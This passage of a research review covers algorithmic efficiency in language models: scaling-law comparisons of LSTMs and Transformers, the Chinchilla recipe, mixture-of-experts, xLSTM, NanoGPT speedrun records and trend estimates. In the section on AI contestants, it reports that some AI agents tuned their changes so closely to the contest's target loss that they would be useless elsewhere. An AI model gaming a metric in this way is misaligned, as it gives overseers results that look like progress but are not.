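| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The two Transformers have nearly parallel curves. If the small difference in their exponents is real, the modern version's multiplier over the Retro one grows by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, while its multiplier over the LSTM nearly doubles. Replacing the AdamW optimiser with the older SGD also left the slope almost unchanged. By the earlier yardstick, the components behave like refinements, and the switch from LSTMs to Transformers is a candidate for a new curve.

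The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The second figure involves some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and the fitted LSTM curve reaches 2.5 only at around 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

### Extrapolating to 2023

Anson Ho and others estimated, from a statistical analysis of published models, that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain this estimate, but at the scale of their small experiments, all the measured changes together came to less than 10×. They therefore extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023.

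| Change | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Correcting the split between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Newer components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the multipliers so that they add up to the total. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same set of changes gives only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give over ten years.

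The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×. Better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. An earlier total was 6,930×, which still appears in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICML conference. The revision halved the total but left the share from scale-dependent changes almost the same.

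Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic because it extends results from tiny models over about five orders of magnitude. The extrapolation for the LSTM is even longer. The first two rows of the table multiply to about 1,300×, so an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the 2023 Transformer, which is about eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run in the experiments.

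Over such distances, small errors in the exponents can change the total greatly. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP at their measured values, and the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it, so the ranking of causes is much more reliable than the total.

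The LSTM's exponent is the least certain number in the calculation. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was standard for LSTMs, but removing it cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, the same improvement would take about eight times the compute, which is as large as the Transformer's entire lead at small scale. The team trained its LSTMs without dropout, but other settings that would improve them may remain undiscovered.

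The set-up may also have handicapped the LSTM more at larger scales. Following earlier practice, the training program traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could use 128. Earlier text probably matters more once a model has learned the easy local patterns, so this limit could have flattened the LSTM's curve. Other evidence on whether architecture changes the exponent is mixed. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a 2021 study of speech data also found steeper curves for Transformers than for LSTMs, but several other studies found little difference between architectures.

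The experiments also don't measure the effect of better training data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, and they leave data out of their total. Epoch AI suspects that data contributed much more. One example it gives is DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Its essay also notes a year when models improved although training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

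### Growth rates depend on the baseline

A multiplier that grows with compute also grows over time if compute budgets do. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and never changes the design. Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the trend for notable models. The company's algorithms then seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. But their advantage over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at twofold, so by that comparison they improve by 0% a year.

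The 63% comes from the exponents. Written in terms of C′, the Transformer's compute, the earlier formula for the multiplier becomes

multiplier ∝ C′^(α′/α − 1)

The multiplier grows as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.33 for the Retro Transformer and 0.39 for the modern one. (The power of 0.28 given earlier relates the same multiplier to the LSTM's compute.) If the multiplier grows roughly as the cube root of compute, a 4.1-fold increase in compute raises it by about 60%.

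In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes reads the historical trend as a growing return on a single switch made around 2018. Apart from the Transformer and the corrected split between model size and data, Byrnes guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. Byrnes was puzzled that the experiments seemed to account for the whole statistical estimate even though they left out methods for handling long texts. The revised total resolves much of this puzzle because it leaves a factor of 6.5 to which those methods could contribute.

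### A recipe that changed the slope

The second row of the 2023 table is the earlier example of a changed slope without a new paradigm: the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 recipe to the 2022 one, known as Chinchilla scaling. To calculate its effect, Gundlach and colleagues take as correct the 2022 study's formula for a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

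For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the two recipes give the following results.

| | 2020 recipe | 2022 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
| Training tokens | 43 billion | 373 billion |
| Loss due to limited model size | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Total loss, with the floor of 1.69 | 2.22 | 2.12 |

The 2020 recipe produces a very large model trained on too little data. The 2022 recipe reaches a loss of 2.22 with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which gives the multiplier of 3.7.

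The multiplier keeps growing because the 2020 recipe increases the number of tokens only as C^0.27. At large budgets, the shortage of data dominates the loss, which then falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or C^(−0.076). With the better split, the loss falls as C^(−0.154), an exponent about twice as large. The multiplier therefore grows, by the formula for it, as C^(1 − 0.076/0.154), or roughly the square root of compute. It is about 7× at 10²³ FLOP and 46× at 10²⁵.

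A developer could switch from one recipe to the other by changing two numbers in a configuration file. The 2020 advice was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves to small models and did not count all the parameters. Byrnes suggests that the error lasted until 2022 because it did little harm before training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. The historical gain is partly hypothetical, since nobody knows how closely many developers followed the 2020 advice.

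### How much mixture-of-experts models gain

Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, which are hard to train well at small scale, and instead used a constant gain of 2× from the literature. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 7 to 11×. The 7× figure comes from a Google study that matched the compute per token of a mixture-of-experts model and a dense one. The 11× figure comes from comparing the chip hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which also differ in many other ways.

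The gain may not be constant either. Forethought cites two studies of how these models scale, one estimating a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grows with compute. A multiplier of 7 instead of 2 would raise the 2023 total to about 11,800×, within a factor of two of the statistical estimate. A gain that grows with compute would also undermine the example of zero growth, because the company's advantage over dense Transformers would increase each year as its models got larger.

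These figures count only arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models also need extra memory and fast links between chips, so their cost advantage is smaller than their FLOP advantage, particularly for a developer without a large cluster.

### Newer rivals to the Transformer

The field has largely abandoned the LSTM, so the LSTM comparison matters less for forecasts than whether any newer design has a steeper curve than the Transformer. One newer design is xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM that also carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. Unlike the LSTM, it can process many tokens in parallel during training. It alternates memory layers with the same kind of feed-forward layers that a Transformer has.

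*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM with a dense Transformer based on Meta's Llama 2. The 672 training runs covered models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and compute budgets up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, far beyond the scale of the LSTM experiments. Throughout this range, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer for the same amount of compute. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM, so a replication by a team with no stake in the result would be valuable.

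The two curves were almost parallel. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.050 for the Transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM, and with 550 tokens per parameter it was 0.049 and 0.047. These values look low next to 0.093 because Beck and colleagues did not subtract a floor for this fit. The floor is constant, so including it flattens the curve of total loss. For example, the small Transformers with an exponent of 0.093 have a slope of only about 0.055 at 10¹⁶ FLOP when the floor is included.

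By the yardstick, xLSTM looks like a refinement despite its different architecture. It shifts the curve without making it steeper, and if the small difference in exponents is real, its lead shrinks slowly as compute grows. The corrected recipe for model size and data, by contrast, changed the exponent without changing the architecture, so there is no simple link between architecture and slope.

Beck and colleagues also found that xLSTM's lead comes from needing less arithmetic to relate tokens to one another, so the same amount of compute can train a larger model. When each design used the best model size for its compute, Transformers and xLSTMs with the same number of parameters reached about the same loss. The saving increases with the length of the text, because xLSTM's arithmetic grows only in proportion to the length. With a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, xLSTM also took 30 to 50% less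 time to start its reply than a Transformer of the same size. The comparison did not include mixture-of-experts Transformers or performance on practical tasks.

xLSTM is also a recurrent network, so its results suggest that recurrence alone did not cause the LSTM's shallow slope. The LSTM in the MIT experiments had a single layer that could only grow wider. A two-layer version did worse and had an even lower exponent, but xLSTM shows that deep recurrent networks can scale well with the right design.

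### Text may set the exponent

Different architectures could have similar exponents because the exponent depends mainly on the text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses statistical properties of a text dataset to predict the exponent, which describes how fast loss falls as training data grows. The predicted exponent was between 0.172 and 0.198 for TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and between 0.116 and 0.166 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The exponents measured in trained Transformers largely overlapped with these ranges. The formula also worked for Transformers with rotary encoding and for a Llama-style model, which agrees with the finding that newer components barely change the exponent.

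*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained Transformers on text from progressively simpler language models, ending with one that chose each word using only the word before it. The scaling exponents changed steadily as the text became simpler. The paper also reproduced several standard scaling results using two-layer Transformers with a context of only 100 tokens, which gives some support to using tiny models in such research.

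If the text sets an upper limit on the exponent, the LSTM may have fallen short of it while the Transformer and xLSTM both come close. A new architecture could then do little to steepen the curve for ordinary web text, and different data or a different way of learning would offer the best chance of a steeper one. Nobody has established such a limit for the largest models.

### Finding large gains with small experiments

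A method that helps only at large scale may be hard to discover. Sanderson and colleagues call such methods compute-dependent. They include the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and the estimated gains are 5 to 50×. Layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which they call compute-independent, each give a gain of about 1.7×.

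Their own experiments only weakly support this division. They trained models of about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps, although the larger model would have needed about 600,000 to finish training.

| Change | Multiplier at about 50 million parameters | Multiplier at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
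| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The multipliers in the first two rows rise with model size, as Sanderson and colleagues expected, but the supposedly compute-independent gain falls by almost half. The larger model's multipliers also conflict with the losses listed beside them. Both attention variants ended with a lower loss than the baseline, so by the paper's definition their multipliers should be at least 1.

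Josephson, one of the researchers, concluded that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A reader commenting on Josephson's summary called this false. The papers that introduced the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention all relied on runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, roughly a ten-millionth of a current frontier run. The reader argued that gains that grow with scale aren't necessarily hard to find if researchers can extrapolate them from small tests.

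The MIT results indicate that any laboratory could have noticed the Transformer's lead over the LSTM in small experiments. The Transformer's fitted curve crosses the LSTM's near 10¹³ FLOP, which is less than a second of work for a modern chip, and at 10¹⁶ FLOP the Transformer is several times more efficient. Small experiments would have shown almost no gain, however, from the better split between model size and data.

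Josephson also discusses the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains.

Forethought argues that if efficiency gains depend on scale, a legal cap on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than forecasts based on the headline trend imply. Using figures from an earlier version of the MIT study, it compares progress between 2017 and 2025 with and without growing compute budgets. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold along the actual path of compute, but would have improved only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, with almost all of that smaller gain coming from the switch to Transformers.

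The reverse policy, letting compute grow while holding back new algorithms, looks harder on the same evidence. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's compute budgets, so someone would soon find it. Forethought expects larger budgets to make it possible to find more methods that nobody can detect at present scales. Nobody knows how many of these methods there are or how strong they are, so the slow progress at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP may be a poor guide to progress at a much larger fixed budget.

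## Public contests: how far one small model can be sped up

Since May 2024, volunteers have publicly run a long series of small experiments on a single model in a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's loss reaches 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public dataset of web pages. At that loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 3.8%.

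The early rules, which appear on Ecosyste.ms' archived project page *RWKV-7*, forbid changing the data, except for how much text the model processes per step. They also cap the number of parameters the model may use per token. Contestants may change almost anything else, and every record comes with its code.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records from 36 contributors up to March 2026 in *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*. These records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31×, or about 4.6% per record on average.

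### What the records changed

METR sorted the records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as tuning a setting or adapting a known technique, gave a speedup of about 21×, and deeper ones multiplied that by about 1.5 to reach the total of 31×. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave 6.7×, adaptations 3.0× and inventions 1.6×. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones, after contestants had caught up with published research.

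Early records came mostly from changes to the architecture. Later ones came from changes to attention and to how work was divided among chips, and then from changes to the optimiser and kernels. The archived list gives times for the early records.

| Change | New time (minutes) | Speedup | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern components, tuned learning rate | 31.4 | 1.43× | Architecture |
| Muon, a new optimiser | 24.9 | 1.26× | Optimiser |
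| Improvements to Muon | 22.3 | 1.12× | Optimiser |
| More modern components, padded embeddings | 15.2 | 1.47× | Mostly architecture |
| Muon's calculations divided among the chips | 13.1 | 1.16× | Systems |
| New version of PyTorch, the software library | 12.0 | 1.09× | Systems |
| Separate parameters for reading and predicting tokens | 10.8 | 1.11× | Architecture |
| Shortcut connections and small tweaks | 8.2 | 1.32× | Architecture |
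| 16-bit numbers for intermediate results | 7.8 | 1.05× | Systems |
| More shortcuts, doubled learning rate | 7.2 | 1.08× | Architecture |

The speedups from the architecture records multiply to about 3.3×, compared with 1.4× from Muon and 1.3× from systems work. This breakdown is rough because some records mix several kinds of change. The next record came mostly from systems work, with contestants gaining about 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for efficient attention.

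The starting code was fairly efficient. It processed 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes, which by the 6ND rule is about 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak. Keeping the chips busier could have sped up the same arithmetic by at most 2.9 times, so most of the 31× speedup had to come from needing less arithmetic or using shorter numbers. By the 7.8-minute record, the model needed 1.7 billion tokens. Time and tokens had both fallen nearly sixfold, so the chips were processing text at about the same speed as at the start. Systems work had roughly offset the time taken by the extra calculations that the new components and optimiser added to each step.

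Later gains came from a broader mix of changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's account from 2025, gives rough savings for 16 of them. Changes to the model and its training saved about 19 seconds, and engineering about 9. One engineering change, setting the number of scalar parameters in the model to 56 or 72 instead of 64, saved 1.5 seconds, and the contributor could only guess why.

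### Muon and larger models

The contest's best-known invention is Muon, an optimiser. The usual optimiser, AdamW, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats each matrix of adjustments as a whole. Such a matrix combines many independent directions of change, a few of which are often far stronger than the rest. Muon makes their strengths roughly equal, so that training also makes progress in the weak directions.

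Calculating the directions explicitly would be too slow. Muon instead repeats a few matrix products, which change each direction's strength s as follows:

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

After five rounds, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.71 and a strength of 0.01 becomes 0.70, so a tenfold difference almost disappears. The contest's developers reported that AdamW needed about 1.5 times as much text as Muon, and that Muon added less than 2% to the running time.

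Developers have since used Muon to train large language models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, though it needed some changes first. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the team that used it for Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, added weight decay (which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero) and adjusted the size of the updates.

Estimates of Muon's advantage at larger scales vary widely. In *Muon* (2025), the optimiser needed 48 to 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) found a speedup of only about 10% in models with 1.2 billion parameters, although a modified version gave 20 to 30% and gained more in longer runs. Differences in how carefully each team tuned AdamW may explain part of the gap.

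The advantage also depends on what researchers measure. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on small language models when measured by training time. The standard Muon code took up more than half of that time. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), Li, Gai and colleagues found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use). AdamW overtook Muon with less data per parameter in larger models. Muon is useful at scale, but none of these results suggests that it starts a new curve.

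There is less evidence about the other changes. In October 2024, the contest's organisers applied the whole recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2 of that size for $233, compared with $576 for the original code. This cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, while the same month's recipe had sped up the small model by about 3.5×. Much of the gain therefore remained in a model twelve times larger.

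### Whether the curve is flattening

The curve has flattened over calendar time. The record fell from 45 minutes to about 3 between May 2024 and January 2025, halving every two months, but the next halving took more than a year. The slowdown was uneven. The record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, and at least one observer concluded that the contest had saturated. It then fell by a fifth in three months and kept falling.

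The gain per record has averaged 4.6%, but it has fallen sharply. The first 19 or so records gained about 16% each, and those since January 2025 have gained a little over 1% each. Followers of the contest have posted a structural-break analysis, which looks for the point where splitting a trend in two most improves the fit. They found the break at the FlexAttention record. On logarithmic axes, the slope of training time against record number was −0.80 before that record and −0.53 after it.

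A constant slope on those axes still means shrinking percentage gains. At −0.53, the gain per record would fall from about 4% just after the break to 0.7% by record 77. METR, however, found that the average percentage gain per record has held steady since January 2025. The two descriptions imply quite different future gains, and the data are too noisy to extrapolate either far.

Foster's S-curve plots performance against effort, and METR estimated that effort in July 2026. Two contributors, who held 25 of the 82 records by then, recalled spending 142 hours on six of them, for a combined gain of 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then scaled up those estimates to match the contributors' figures. Since January 2025, a 1% speedup has taken about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. The effort needed for each 1% barely changed as the record fell from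 3 minutes to 1.5.

By this measure the recent curve has not flattened, since equal amounts of work keep producing equal percentage gains. Earlier, a 1% gain had cost only about $200, but contestants were then borrowing ideas that other researchers had paid to develop. The estimate covers a single doubling of speed, and METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range. It also leaves out general thinking time, which one contributor put at about 500 hours. Including that time would raise the cost since January 2025 by more than a third.

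### AI contestants

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system together with a human. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, although many recent human records were no deeper. According to *Aster* (2026), three of them gained between 0.9% and 1.6%. For the fourth, the AI system Station found that compiled code had been ignoring one of the model's settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

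METR's July study compared AI and human work by cost. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human contestants would achieve the same speedup. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR started six AI models from record 78, at 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 on computing and model use over five days.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the runs, because training results vary by chance. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only 50 to 60% of those gains and described most of the agents' work as fiddling with knobs. Some changes were tuned so closely to the target loss that they would be useless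 elsewhere.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% speedup cost people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400.

Newer models are much better at a related task. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time and rewards better optimisers. The agents started from 3,290 steps and had no internet access. After 24 hours, Claude Fable 5's best run had saved 280 steps and GPT-5.5's 56. Fable eventually reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap to the best human result of 2,600. No run produced a fundamentally new method. The strongest agents mainly ran more careful experiments and retested old ideas after changing the recipe.

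AI systems have set further records in the main contest. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that a system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds and closed 18% of the gap to the hardware limit. Those figures imply a limit of about 67 seconds, presumably for the current recipe, since a recipe that needed less arithmetic would have a lower limit.

*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (METR, 2026) found no clear acceleration in the contest up to August. Agents that search cheaply and carefully could still keep refinements coming for longer, even if they never invent a new kind of model.

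### What a two-minute run cannot reveal

The records include only the ideas that worked. The contributors METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one tried about 30 in three days to find one that worked. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a student project that tested a couple of dozen changes and saved 0.6 seconds with one of them. The students called the existing recipe "a tight local optimum", meaning that contestants had tuned its parts to one another for so long that almost any replacement made it worse.

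Some of the failures might have succeeded in a longer run. Several optimisers the students tried rely on slowly changing averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, and the record run lasted about 1,440. The contest therefore selects against methods that help only with more compute. It also could not have revealed the corrected split between model size and data, because its model size and dataset are fixed.

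Judging entries by training time also puts new architectures at a disadvantage. In 2024 the developer of RWKV-7, a recurrent network, entered a model of the same size in an unofficial version of the contest. The model reached the target loss in about as many steps as the Transformer of the time, but the developer described the code as inefficient and asked for help with kernels.

### Nanochat

Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the code the speedrun started from, also runs nanochat, a project that relaxes some of these limits. Contestants may change the training data, but their improvements must work for models of several depths. The target is the full-size GPT-2 of 2019, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. Models are measured by CORE, a combined score on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

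Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's comparison of training costs. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, for about $43,000. By January 2026, nanochat could beat GPT-2's score after three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold each year. Karpathy credits the speedrun with many of the improvements.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how the factor of 600 might break down.

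| Source | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Better training data | 8× | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5× | 25% |
| Systems work | 2.5× | 14% |

Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly rise in arithmetic per dollar. Byrnes guessed the other three, choosing plausible values that multiply to the right total. The large share for data is reasonable, because OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat uses a selection of educational pages that suits tests of knowledge. Better data might help much less if the models were compared by their loss on ordinary web text.

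Excluding hardware, Byrnes's factors multiply to 100×. METR cites two estimates of progress since 2019 on the speedrun, which has public code and a precise target. Parker Whitfill estimates that training time on fixed hardware fell by a factor of 707, and Hans Gundlach estimates that cost fell by a factor of about 75.

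## Trend statistics: how fast efficiency has improved

A contest measures progress on one small model under fixed rules. To estimate how fast the whole field has improved, statisticians have to use models that companies and universities trained for their own purposes, with different data and budgets.

Some studies measure how fast the compute needed to train a model of a given quality has fallen. The best known, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and others, 2024), is the source of the 22,000-fold figure that the MIT researchers tried to explain with their experiments. It used more than 200 evaluations of language models and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used test scores instead of loss and found that the compute needed fell sixfold each year.

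Other studies track the price of using a finished model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the total fall at 13-fold a year.

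| Source | What became cheaper | Data | Years | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | Training compute for a given loss | Over 200 evaluations of language models | 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Up to 2025 | 6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model at a given score, through better algorithms only | Prices of open models | Up to 2025 | 3× |
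| Roodman and Bye | Running a model at a given score, for any reason | Cheapest model at each score on five benchmarks | 2023–2026 | 13× |
| Amodei | A given result, in dollars | A guess, with no published data | Early 2025 | 4× |

Three of these rates are similar, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating that similarity as confirmation. Reductions in the cost of training and in the cost of use are different quantities, and each estimate combines several causes.

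### Fitting a trend to loss

The 2024 study started from the scaling law with two inputs, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and added a productivity factor to each:

L = E + A/(N · q_N)^α + B/(D · q_D)^β

Ho and the others assumed that both factors grow exponentially with the calendar year Y, from a reference year Y₀:

q_N = e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and q_D = e^(b(Y − Y₀))

A model from a later year therefore performs as if it had more parameters and more data. Each year, a developer can divide N by e^a and D by e^b and still reach the same loss. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(a + b). A halving time of 8 months corresponds to a + b = 1.04, or 2.8× a year. The 22,000× gain from 2012 to 2023 averages slightly less, about 2.5× a year. With updated data, Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval is 1.5× to 64× a year.

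This equation treats improvement in methods as a function of time alone and gives every model the same exponents, whether it is an LSTM or a Transformer. Suppose that all developers switched to the Transformer in 2018, never improved it again, and multiplied their compute by g each year. The logarithm of the reducible loss would then fall by α′ ln g a year, where α′ is the Transformer's exponent. A fit that used the LSTM exponent α would attribute α ln g of that fall to compute and the remaining (α′ − α) ln g to time. With the exponents from the MIT experiments (α = 0.067 and α′ = 0.093), 28% of the annual fall would be counted as algorithmic progress, even though methods had not improved since 2018.

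A real fit would give an exponent between the two, so the error would probably be smaller. But the example shows why one change of architecture can produce a smooth trend, because compute budgets grew smoothly and the Transformer's advantage grew with them. Forethought converts the MIT results into doubling times for efficiency and gets about 7 months when compute grows as it actually did, but 13 months when compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

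### Whitfill's correction

The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the result. If model size is not a constraint and the floor is zero, the true relationship is

ln L = ln B − β · (ln D + b(Y − Y₀) + ε)

where ε measures how far a developer's methods are ahead of that year's average. Statisticians cannot observe ε, so they leave it out. This does no harm if ε is unrelated to the size of the dataset. But developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

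The bias can go in either direction. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the fit counts part of the effect of their skill as an effect of data, so it overestimates β and underestimates b, the rate of progress. The reverse happens if developers with better methods use less data because they can stay ahead without buying more. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between skill and the logarithm of dataset size lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and one of −0.5 raised it to 93%. These figures depend heavily on how much the simulated developers differ in skill.

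The evidence suggests that the 2024 study's estimate of b is too high. Experiments that hold the methods fixed put β at about 0.37, while the study's fit gave about 0.04. Since b is the yearly improvement divided by β, a value of β nine times too small makes b nine times too large. If this correction applied to the whole trend, the halving time would increase from 8 months to 6 years, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 12% a year.

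That correction is probably too strong. Whitfill calls it a first-pass estimate and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and the others had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. With the β of 0.28 from the original Chinchilla formula, the factor would be seven instead of nine. To settle the question, researchers would need experiments in which they set the methods and compute themselves, or an event, such as a late chip delivery, that changed a developer's compute but not its methods.

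### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss on a standard text dataset says little about how well a model writes programs, and a single benchmark soon becomes too easy to separate the best models. Ho and colleagues got round the second problem by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Their formula is

score = σ(s · (C − H))

where C is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both. A computer chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores. GPT-4, from March 2023, came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

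The next step was to relate capability to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + q

Here k is the return to compute and q is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each includes several sizes that Meta trained in the same way. The average estimate was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among the best models, q rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with ln F lower by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, which means using about one-sixth of the compute.

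This result is very sensitive to k. Compute requirements fall 4-fold a year with the value from Llama 2 and 20-fold with the value from Llama 3.1. Across the three generations, the confidence intervals run from 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 gave such a different k, and they call the assumption of a constant k the most important weakness of their method. Better algorithms could change the return to compute, as the Transformer seems to have done, but they had too little data to test this.

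The same equation gives a rough division of recent progress between better methods and more compute. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, and better methods account for about 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.25 would require about 4.5 times as much compute each year. That is close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI measures directly, so the two parts of the estimate are at least consistent.

Some researchers avoid equations like these by picking a capability level and finding the least compute any model needed to reach it each year. With so few models to compare, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that fivefold gain would become a 244-million-fold improvement in efficiency.

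In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found that published estimates of efficiency gains have intervals that together run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's own guess, which includes training after pretraining, was around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho found the 10× rate suspicious because it would imply a gain of about a million-fold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose designs don't look very different.

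### What falling prices measure

A price includes the seller's profit as well as the cost of computing. To limit the effect of competition on profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open models, which any company can host, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, for a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, hardware improved by about 1.3× a year and algorithms by 3.22× (90% interval 1.54× to 6.75×).

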